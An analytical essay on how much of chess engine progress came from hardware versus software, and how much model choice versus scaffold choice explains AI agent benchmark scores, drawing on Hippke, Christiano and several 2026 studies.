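An engine's strength depends largely on how many positions it examines before each move, so a tester can imitate an old computer by giving the engine less time on a new one. Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that has no neural network, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). One rating list rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on an older AMD processor, with 15 minutes for 40 moves. On that processor, the engine examined about 777,000 positions per second, or 17.5 million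 per move. On a computer ten times faster, it could examine the same number in just over two seconds. Hippke had the engine play a copy of itself that was given half the time, recorded how many rating points the copy lost, and repeated this for twelve halvings.

| Positions per move | Estimated rating | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
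| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Each row has a sixteenth of the computation of the row above. This reduction lowers the rating by nine times as many points at the bottom of the table as at the top. Games between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate rating differences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but this exaggeration wouldn't explain such a large difference.

### Christiano's two matches

Because returns to computation vary so much, a single figure for software progress in chess can mislead. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to address this problem and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it well. He wanted to know how quickly AI software might improve if AI systems did much of the research, and chess had an unusually long record of software progress.

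Christiano attributes progress in chess to three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Erdil and Besiroglu explain the third factor by pointing out that some methods have an advantage only on large inputs. People with small computers would be right to use a cruder method, so switching away from it later is partly a response to better hardware.

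The experiment pits an old engine against a new one in two matches. The first runs the old engine on hardware from its own time and measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much computation the old engine needs to keep up. Suppose the new engine can win with 1% of the old hardware's computation, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the modern hardware's computation to keep up. Software has then improved 100-fold at the job the old engine was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

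The match on old hardware can understate software progress, because few people still write engines for tiny computers. Christiano suggested using whichever modern engine works best on them. He also wanted to leave out opening books and endgame tables produced with large computers. An old machine could read these files but could never have generated them, so counting them as software would credit software with gains that came from modern hardware.

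Software can become adapted to a particular compute budget without anyone planning it. Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of fast games, because long games would take too much time. The engine therefore improves most at the few million positions per move that those games allow, and nobody optimises it for much smaller budgets. Developers of scaffolds also have to choose a budget for their tests. The same pattern appears in language model training. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, work best at large scale, so a small training run would miss much of their benefit.

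### A new engine on an old computer

Hippke had already run something close to the match on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. In 1997, Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to reach that level. He estimated that better software was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The gain was smaller on even slower machines, because no program can do much with so little computation.

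In 2020, Hippke estimated that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on hardware from 1994, using general processor benchmarks to convert its speed to old machines. In 2021, he instead looked up how fast Stockfish 8 had run on old processors, and concluded that it would have reached that level on hardware from 1997. Ordinary PC engines of the time reached it in about 2006, so Stockfish 8 still has a lead of roughly ten years. Thompson and colleagues repeat the 1994 date.

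Both dates are uncertain. Hippke thinks the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few for older machines. He also didn't reduce the memory to what those machines had, which favours Stockfish. But he ran Stockfish unchanged, and a programmer who adapted it to a 1990s processor could probably make it several times faster.

### An old engine on a new computer

The opposite match was harder to run. Christiano had suggested Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, but versions of Fritz from before 2001 lack the interface that modern testing software uses. Hippke instead tried Rebel 6, another leading engine of the 1990s, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a current version of Stockfish, which shows that the gap is large but not how large.

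He then compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast. With 8 times as much computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points.

The share of progress that computation explains depends on the size of the gap between the versions. The gap is 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit new versions against old ones, but only 379 on a rating list that includes many other engines. Hippke divided 189 by each figure and concluded that computation explains 30 to 50% of the progress and software explains the rest. He played only blitz games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that longer games would give similar results.

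These percentages probably overstate hardware's share. The gap in the team's tests is between versions that run at the same speed, so it contains only the gain from software. Someone who moved from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 processor to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 processor would gain both the 189 points and the 631. Hardware's share of that total is

$$\frac{189}{189 + 631} \approx 23\%.$$

If the rating list's figure of 379 also compares the versions at equal speed, using it puts hardware's share at 33%. Measuring both contributions in computation avoids the rating scale. Hardware provided a factor of 8 (three doublings) and software a factor of 32 (five doublings), so hardware provided three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

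The direct measurement of 32 also helps check studies that convert ratings into computation. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats a rating gain of $\Delta E$ for Stockfish as equivalent to multiplying computation by $\exp(\Delta E/143)$. A gap of 379 points would then equal a factor of 14, and a gap of 631 points a factor of 83. The measured value lies between these two factors, but the conversion turns an error in the rating gap into a much larger error in the compute-equivalent gain.

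Hippke later tested Rebel 6 again on a rented server. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which implies a gap of about 941 ± 63 rating points. That puts Rebel at roughly 2689 on modern hardware, compared with 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. The total gain from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish 13 on the modern machine was 1,215 points, and about 200 times more computation accounted for only 274 of them, or 23%. The total could be off by a fair amount because the ratings at either end come from different lists.

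Both experiments count the gain from hardware first, so they attribute any interaction between hardware and software to software. Hippke concluded that software's share grows as the period gets longer, because each further doubling of computation improves the old engine less.

### A fixed old level or the newest level

Further measurements led Christiano to think that whether hardware or software progress mattered more depends on the target. He compared Fritz, the 1995 champion, with Stockfish 8, choosing a version without a neural network so that computation used for training wouldn't affect the result. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner, and a team with modern hardware could have spent far more than 1,000 times less. By this measure, hardware progress was several times as important as software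 progress.

If the target is the level of play in 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs' gains from extra compute flatten too soon for anyone to scale them up to that level. Rebel is an intermediate case. It needed 16 million positions per move to play about as well as Stockfish 13 did with 20,000, or 800 times as many. So the software gain was a factor of around 50 at the level of the 1995 champion and 800 at the level Rebel reaches on a modern machine, and it may have no finite value at Stockfish 13's full strength. These figures don't lie on one curve, because they come from different pairs of engines and Stockfish 13 has a neural network trained on modern computers. But the gain does grow with the level of play, as Christiano described.

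A toy formula from the discussion of these results shows how this can happen. Suppose that an engine's rating $R$ depends on computation $C$ and on time $t$, with all constants left out:

$$R = \log(\log C) + t.$$

The $t$ on its own stands for steady software progress. If computation grows exponentially, so that $C = e^t$, then $\log C = t$ and

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{1}{t} + 1.$$

Hardware contributes $1/t$, which shrinks over time, while software always contributes 1. Hardware therefore provides most of the progress before $t = 1$ and software provides most of it afterwards, even though each advances at a constant pace. Either one's share of progress in the early period would be a poor forecast of its share in the later one.

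Forecasts of dangerous capabilities can concern either a fixed level of capability or the newest level. If a leading agent has just managed to break into a certain kind of network, a forecast of how soon cheaper systems will do the same concerns a fixed level, and the relevant figure is how much computation better software saves in reaching it. A forecast of when any agent will first manage a harder attack concerns the newest level. Old software may be unable to reach that level with any amount of computation, so a compute-equivalent gain may have no meaningful value. The same distinction affects laws that set a fixed amount of training compute.

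### Why other studies credit hardware with more

Thompson and colleagues reached a very different result. They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. For Go, with 104 data points since 1990, the figure per tenfold increase was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

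The 88% measures how closely two quantities moved together. Chess software also improved fairly steadily over those decades. If software and hardware improve together, a regression on hardware alone attributes the progress from both to hardware. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. In Christiano's terms, their figure covers bigger computers, adaptation, and probably some of the plain software improvement.

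They measured computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examined per second, which creates a further problem. A programmer can raise that number on the same machine by writing faster code, so some software progress is counted as hardware progress.

The lower figure for Go fits this explanation, because Go software improved less evenly. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising moves more deeply than others. It greatly improved play without a matching jump in hardware, so ratings tracked computing power less closely.

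The average of 242 points also hides how widely the effect of computation varies in Hippke's table. A tenfold cut in computation lowers Stockfish 8's rating by about 70 points at the top of the table and by more than 800 at the bottom. A forecaster who applied the sixty-year average to a modern engine would greatly overestimate the gain from the next tenfold increase.

A 2022 chess study by Adamczewski held processor speed fixed while comparing engines. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, hardware was about twice as important as software in explaining historical progress. Across these chess studies, hardware's share of progress ranges from under a quarter to almost nine tenths. The studies cover different periods and levels of play, and only some ran old and new engines at controlled speeds. Those that did are better evidence about causes, but they cover only a few pairs of engines.

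### Engines with a trained network

In the comparisons so far, the core was a computer. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that a trained network could be the core of a chess engine. The network learned by playing against itself. Given a position, it identifies promising moves (its policy output) and estimates who is likely to win (its value output). Its weights don't change during a game. An ordinary program written by people, which has roughly the role of a scaffold, runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the network repeatedly to decide which lines to explore.

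Stockfish arrived at a similar combination differently. In 2020, its developers kept their existing search and added a small network that evaluates positions quickly on an ordinary processor. *Estimating Idea Production* shows a visible jump in Stockfish's efficiency that year.

The best-known measurement of a Go network with and without search comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated the full program at 5185 and its network alone at 3055. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3144 on the same scale. Adding search to the same weights raised the rating by more than 2,100 points.

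*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) has even more useful chess results, because they include two networks, each with and without search. One is AlphaZero's. The other is a stronger network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's design. Each version played 400 games against every other version. The versions below without search chose moves using only the value output.

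| | No search | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela's network | 2418 | 2858 |

This is a complete two-by-two comparison. Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's network and 440 to Leela's. Switching to Leela's better network adds 426 points without search and 388 with it. The interaction is −38 points, which is small next to the separate gains and close to the margin of error, so it makes little difference here which change one counts first. The time leap test is nearly a tie, at 2470 for the weaker network with search and 2418 for the stronger network without it.

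The same four combinations compare differently on chess puzzles, where search raises the share solved from 82.0% to 95.6% for AlphaZero's network and from 95.9% to 99.6% for Leela's. The gain in percentage points is much smaller for Leela's network, the better of the two, because it already solves nearly all the puzzles without search. But search cuts the failures of AlphaZero's network by a factor of about 4 and those of Leela's by a factor of about 10. Most tests of AI agents report percentages, so a scaffold gap that narrows as models improve could be due to the percentage scale alone.

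The test is limited because the two engines differ in their training as well as their networks, and Ruoss and colleagues warn that such comparisons come with many caveats. A player without search evaluates the position after each legal move, about 30 per turn, while the search ran 400 simulations, so part of the apparent gain from the search program comes from more inference compute. Developers also tune these networks to be fast and to work well inside a search, so a network designed to play alone might do better than Leela's did.

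Ruoss and colleagues built such a network to test how much of a search-based engine's skill they could train into the weights. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds per move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15 billion evaluations. The network simply picks the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

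But against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2711 for the Stockfish setting it was trained on. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do, and that ratings from humans and bots may not be comparable. They could not tell whether a larger network would close the remaining gap to Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, describes a network designed for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it similar in size to theirs play better with less computation. So a better design can provide some of the benefit of search without a larger network.

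Even the player "without search" needed some outside help. The network's only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also sometimes played aimlessly in won games, because it rated several winning moves equally and had no memory of its plan. Ruoss and colleagues added code that checks for repetitions and, in clearly won positions, uses Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves. A result for "the model alone" can easily include a little scaffolding.

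Training and search can also substitute for each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players of different sizes on Hex, a simple board game. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less compute during play to reach the same strength, until there was almost no search left to remove. Jones tested only one game on small boards, and the ratio may be quite different elsewhere. Still, the result shows that two equally strong systems can have used very different amounts of training compute.

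Substitution has limits when the old core is too weak. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it looks at only one line per move, a level older Go programs couldn't reach on large computing clusters. The reader credited this mainly to hardware that made it practical to train large networks. But such networks run poorly on old machines. Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s Pentium, and some old computers couldn't hold a large network in memory.

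### From board games to language-model agents

The equivalent of slowing an engine down is to give an AI agent less inference compute and measure its score at several budgets. Hippke's table suggests that testing at a single budget could be badly misleading, since the same cut in compute can barely lower the score or remove most of it. The results for AlphaZero and Leela also show that a program around fixed weights can add about as much as a much better network, and that the two gains can largely add up. Only a test can show whether they add up for a given model and scaffold.

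Chess and Go, however, have exact rules that a program can apply with very little computation. An engine can try a million continuations, undo each one and know exactly what position it leads to. An AI agent working on a live computer system often can't undo a command, and it can only guess how a person will respond to an email. Each step it considers may also require a slow and expensive call to the model. A scaffold that simply searched through possible actions, as an engine does, would therefore be impractical for many tasks.

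Search also needs a way to recognise success. The rules of chess define checkmate, but an agent's scaffold may have no reliable test of whether a report is accurate or a plan is sound. Some dangerous capabilities are easier to test than others. In a cyberattack, an agent can often try an exploit on a copy of the target and see at once whether it works, much as in a game. A biological protocol may take weeks to test in a laboratory, and a failure may not reveal which step went wrong. Scaffolds that rely on many attempts will therefore probably help more with cyberattacks than with biology, unless someone finds a quick and accurate way to simulate the experiments.

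In other ways, a scaffold can do more for a language model than search does for a chess network. Search only works out what already follows from the rules and the position, whereas a scaffold can give a model new information through access to the web, a compiler or a company's files. Without a scaffold, even a very capable language model would score zero on many tasks. The gap between a bare network and a full engine is therefore a poor guide to the scaffold gap, which compares two working scaffolds.

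Chess may also be an unusually regular case. Another reader objected to Christiano's proposal, arguing that fields with long, consistent records are those where progress has been slow and steady, and that other problems have gone from impossible to easy within a few years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* supports this description of chess. The largest notable jump on the Swedish list of computer ratings from 1984 to 2018 was worth about four years of ordinary progress. In reply to a similar objection, Christiano said that returns to research in several fields are still some evidence about the next one. That seems right for the general size of software gains, but a smooth record in chess is weak evidence that scaffolds will improve smoothly.

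## How much does the scaffold change what today's AI agents score?

Changing only the scaffold can shift an agent's score by more than 30 percentage points, or have no measurable effect. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether models or scaffolds account for more of the differences in agents' scores. Their results imply that models account for anywhere from 3% to about 90%. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each study compared, and what it held constant.

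### The same model in different scaffolds

Some of the largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that tests models in more than one scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) collects HAL's results for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent but 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 46% and 12%. SWE-agent is designed for fixing bugs, while the generalist scaffold is also used for web browsing and science tasks and requires the model to take every action by writing Python code. The 34-point gaps therefore partly reflect how poorly a general scaffold can suit a specific kind of task.

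*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a basic loop of model calls and tool use. The second has the same model serve in turn as planner, actor and rater. The third makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 6 points.

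The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also lacked the other two scaffolds' text editor and had a web browser instead of their search tool. Those two scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus about equally, so the tools could explain much of their lead over ReAct.

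In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found no statistically significant difference when it compared its own scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR usually measures time horizons with ReAct and with Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and others rate them. Sceptics wondered whether Claude Code and Codex would do much better, because the companies had put so much work into them. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. To see how much chance could matter, it randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

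METR checked for some ways the test could have been unfair. It raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, which barely changed the result, and rescored correct answers that its software had rejected over stray spaces. Claude Code and Codex were still at a disadvantage because people mostly use them while checking on the work, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may suit Codex better, though it doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon. The test could have missed a moderate gain from these scaffolds, but it makes a very large one unlikely for these two models.

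The result for Opus 4.5 seems to conflict with another result that Zhang and colleagues cite. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified, the same model scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The two comparisons used different tasks and budgets, but they also measured Claude Code against different scaffolds. Claude Code can be well ahead of one scaffold and level with another, even a very simple one like ReAct.

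A broader comparison of working products supports this reading. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on 274 tasks such as updating records and preparing reports. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Each combination ran only once per task, so chance accounts for some of that gap. The tenth model, a fairly small one called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode scaffold but 25.9 in Goose, and it also did badly in Nanobot. Across the other five scaffolds, including OpenCode, its scores differed by only 6.8 points. Two of the other models scored higher in Goose than in any other scaffold, so Goose is not simply a bad scaffold.

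A gap of 5 to 10 points is therefore a reasonable guess for a capable model and two competent scaffolds, while gaps of 30 points or more usually involve a scaffold that suits the model or the task poorly. Part of a better scaffold's advantage is that the agent more often finishes and submits its work. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested five openly available models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. On questions about long patient histories, one model's score ranged from 49% to 77% depending on the scaffold. Across the models, scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave a usable answer than in how accurate it was on the questions answered in every scaffold.

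### Equal accuracy at a lower price

A scaffold can also lower the cost of reaching a given score. Gundlach and colleagues compared the accuracy and cost of 18 models on HAL. In some cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so the largest of these savings would equal roughly two years of model progress.

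That is the extreme case. Some specialist scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens, and the one for GAIA made some models less accurate. Spending more doesn't reliably help either. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much to run in the Nanobot scaffold as in OpenClaw, yet fully completed fewer tasks in Nanobot. On the harder questions in Starace's test, the combination of model and scaffold that cost the least per correct answer was also the most accurate.

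Gundlach and colleagues also examined whether the choice of model or scaffold explains more of the variation in scores. A regression that predicted an agent's score from only its cost and the benchmark explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity to this regression improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did.

Because this regression includes cost, it measures value for money. Stronger models tend to cost more per token, so the regression attributes to the model's identity only the performance beyond what its cost would predict. A buyer with a fixed budget needs that comparison, but a forecaster who wants to know when any agent will first manage a dangerous task does not, because a state or a rich criminal group might pay for the most expensive model.

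The regression also favours scaffolds because most scaffolds on the leaderboard run on only one benchmark, so each one's estimate can match that benchmark closely. A model gets a single estimate for all the benchmarks, even if it codes well and browses the web badly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results are relative to a baseline, HAL's generalist scaffold, and that the specialist scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to do as well elsewhere.

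### Splitting ability between model and scaffold

Other studies ignore cost and use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and calculates the chance of a correct answer from the difference between them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treated agents as test-takers and coding tasks as questions. They assumed that an agent's ability is the model's ability plus the scaffold's. If that is right, a scaffold adds the same amount to every model's ability, with no interaction between model and scaffold.

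Ge and colleagues tested their method on combinations whose model and scaffold had each appeared in the data, but never together. For a randomly chosen success and failure on SWE-bench Verified, the method rated the success as more likely 93% of the time. A rule based only on how often other agents had solved each task did so 85% of the time. Much of the method's accuracy therefore comes from estimates of task difficulty, so it is weak evidence about scaffolds. Ge and colleagues also warn that the simple sum may stop working as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

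In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found clear interactions between scaffold and model in submissions to the same benchmark. A scaffold from the software company EPAM solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more when both used Claude Sonnet 4. The interaction is the difference between those two leads, 44 tasks. Six of the nine interactions they could test were too large to attribute to chance. Sometimes changing the model reversed the order of the scaffolds. EPAM's did better than the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o.

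Scores also differed widely between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine of them and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range across scaffolds was 15.6 points for models with at least two scaffolds, compared with a median range across models of 12.0 points for scaffolds with at least two models. Liu and colleagues also found that a simple sum of model and scaffold effects fitted the scores almost perfectly in the part of the data where models and scaffolds overlapped, but a close fit was nearly inevitable because that part has only 20 average scores and the sum has 16 adjustable numbers.

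Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, brought the two approaches together in November by adding a term for the particular pair. If $p$ is the chance that a run solves a task, the equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pair}} - b_{\text{task}}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the chance of success is 50% and has no upper or lower limit. $\mu$ is what the model contributes in any scaffold, $\gamma$ is what the scaffold contributes with any model, and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. $\delta$ covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a run, including the interaction, luck, and any unrecorded difference in budget or scaffold version. Bulut estimated the variance of $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ across runs and expressed each as a share of their total.

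| Runs included | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy. Of the 111 models in it, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Suppose a company enters its own model in its own scaffold, neither appears anywhere else, and the agent's estimated ability is 3. The equation fits equally well if the model contributes 2 and the scaffold 1, or the reverse. More tasks wouldn't help, because performance on every task depends only on the sum. The method still produces a split, but that split comes mainly from an assumption about how model and scaffold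 effects are distributed.

Bulut therefore kept removing runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until no such runs remained. This left ten models and ten scaffolds. The model's share rose to 81%, but with so few models and scaffolds, the uncertainty is large: 54 to 93% for the model, 2 to 39% for the scaffold and 2 to 14% for the pair. The scaffold's range just includes the 38% from the first row.

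Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, gives firmer numbers because more than half of its models were run in several scaffolds and most runs made five attempts at each task. Across all its runs, the range is 82 to 93% for models and 4 to 14% for scaffolds. On both benchmarks, the equation fitted significantly worse without the pair term. Interactions therefore exist, as Liu and colleagues said, but a simple sum is still a good approximation for most purposes, as Ge and colleagues said.

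Knowing the scaffold did little to improve predictions. Bulut tested the equation on held-back runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs. Its Terminal-Bench predictions were off by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 when the prediction was just the same model's average score in other runs. For new pairings of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, the two methods were about equal, with average errors of 7.4 and 7.2 points respectively.

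The scaffold can have a large effect on scores even if it explains only a small share of their variance. In the 35 crossed runs, the scaffold's variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.92 in log-odds. Replacing an average scaffold with one that is a standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%. The scaffold's share is only 14% because a model that is a standard deviation better would raise that chance to about 91%. On Terminal-Bench, the better scaffold would raise it to about 62%. Shares of this size are therefore compatible with the 15-point differences that Liu and colleagues report.

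These estimates come from whatever agents people chose to submit, and a team that is good at building scaffolds may also choose better models. The estimates are also sensitive to bad data. Bulut found two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores, and including those runs would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

### How the choice of models changes the split

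The model's share also depends on how much the models in a study differ. The scores that Yao and colleagues published are convenient for showing this, because every model ran in every scaffold. One can average each model over the scaffolds and each scaffold over the models, and count whatever these averages don't explain as interaction. Doing this for all ten models, and again after leaving out one or two of them, gives very different splits:

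| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The rows differ only in which models they include. Qwen's collapse in two scaffolds produces most of the interaction in the first row, so leaving Qwen out raises the share of variance explained by the choice of model. Of the remaining nine models, Gemma scores lowest in every scaffold, by more than 5 points in all but Claude Code, and accounts for most of the model variance in the second row. The other eight models average between 65.8 and 70.7, so the choice among them makes little difference to the average score. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once per task, so the interaction column also includes some random variation.

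Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment near one end of this range. They chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built three deliberately different scaffolds. The minimal one had no retries, checks or way to shorten the context, while the fullest checked every step and could return to an earlier state. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Splitting their nine average scores as in the table attributes 88% of the variance to scaffolds and 3% to models.

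Zhang and colleagues' claim is consistent with Bulut's because they limit it to long tasks and models of similar ability, whereas the runs on SWE-bench Verified date from October 2023 to September 2026 and include models years apart. The study by Wang and colleagues falls in between. Its five models are all fairly small but not closely matched, its scaffolds are all working products, and scaffolds and interactions together account for about a quarter of the variance.

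A scaffold can remove the model's influence on the score altogether. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results automatically. Agents using Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also contributed to the problem because it checked the form of the submission and not whether the records were right. Separating the models required both making them handle these steps themselves and comparing their records with the true ones. With both changes, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

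The most useful range of models for a forecast depends on its question. Results from closely matched models are relevant to estimating how much further a leading developer's agent could get with a different scaffold, but a leaderboard that spans the past two years is more relevant to comparing a model from two years ago with a current one.

### Whether scaffolds agree on which model is best

Evaluators often only need to know which model is the most capable. A scaffold that raises every model equally doesn't affect the answer, however large the increase, but an interaction can. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, published in October, measured how well scaffolds agree about the relative abilities of models on HAL's nine benchmarks. With a large number of tasks, their measure is approximately

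$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ stands for variance. A value of 1 means that any two scaffolds would give the same picture of the models, and 0 means that one says nothing about the other.

The estimates run from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. They are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The likely range is 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. Despite the high average on CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues found that two of its scaffolds tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

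Adding tasks would do little to make the model ranking more reliable. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, because every new task would run in the same two scaffolds. Rankings of complete agents were much more reliable, at 0.94 or higher on every benchmark. An evaluator can therefore be confident which of the tested agents is best and still be unsure which model is best.

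Hardy and colleagues also combined all nine benchmarks, without adjusting for cost, and found about even odds that scaffolds vary more than models in overall ability. Since their data come from the leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues used, the advantage for scaffolds in the earlier regression probably owes much to its adjustment for cost and its set of models. Scaffolds did seem to matter more than models for which individual tasks an agent solves, with a probability of 84%. Two scaffolds can have the same average score but solve different tasks. This could matter for dangerous capabilities, because a cyberattack may depend on a single step that an agent can complete with only one of the two scaffolds.

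One possible reason for disagreement is that some models do best in their own developer's scaffold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, found this advantage on long tasks, for example when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's own software. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks and found that how well models ranked in their native scaffolds depended on the type of task. It used one run per task and did not match budgets, so some of this variation may be noise. METR's results for Claude Code and Codex show that a native scaffold can also bring no measurable gain. A reference scaffold may therefore put some developers' models at a disadvantage, but testing is needed to tell which ones.

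### A share of variance is not a share of progress

In Bulut's figures, models account for about 80 or 90% of the differences among agents on a leaderboard, and scaffolds for most of the rest. These figures don't show how much each contributed to progress, which is the change in the best available agent between two dates. The split for progress can be completely different.

Suppose three models score 30, 40 and 50 in 2025, all in the same scaffold, and 50, 60 and 70 a year later in a new one. Models account for all of the variance within each year, but the scaffold accounts for all of the progress from one year to the next. Combining both years attributes 60% of the variance to scaffolds and 40% to models, which matches neither the variance within a year nor the progress between years. The scaffold's share of variance can also overstate scaffold progress. If twenty hobbyists submit poor scaffolds,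 that share rises even though the best agent is no better.

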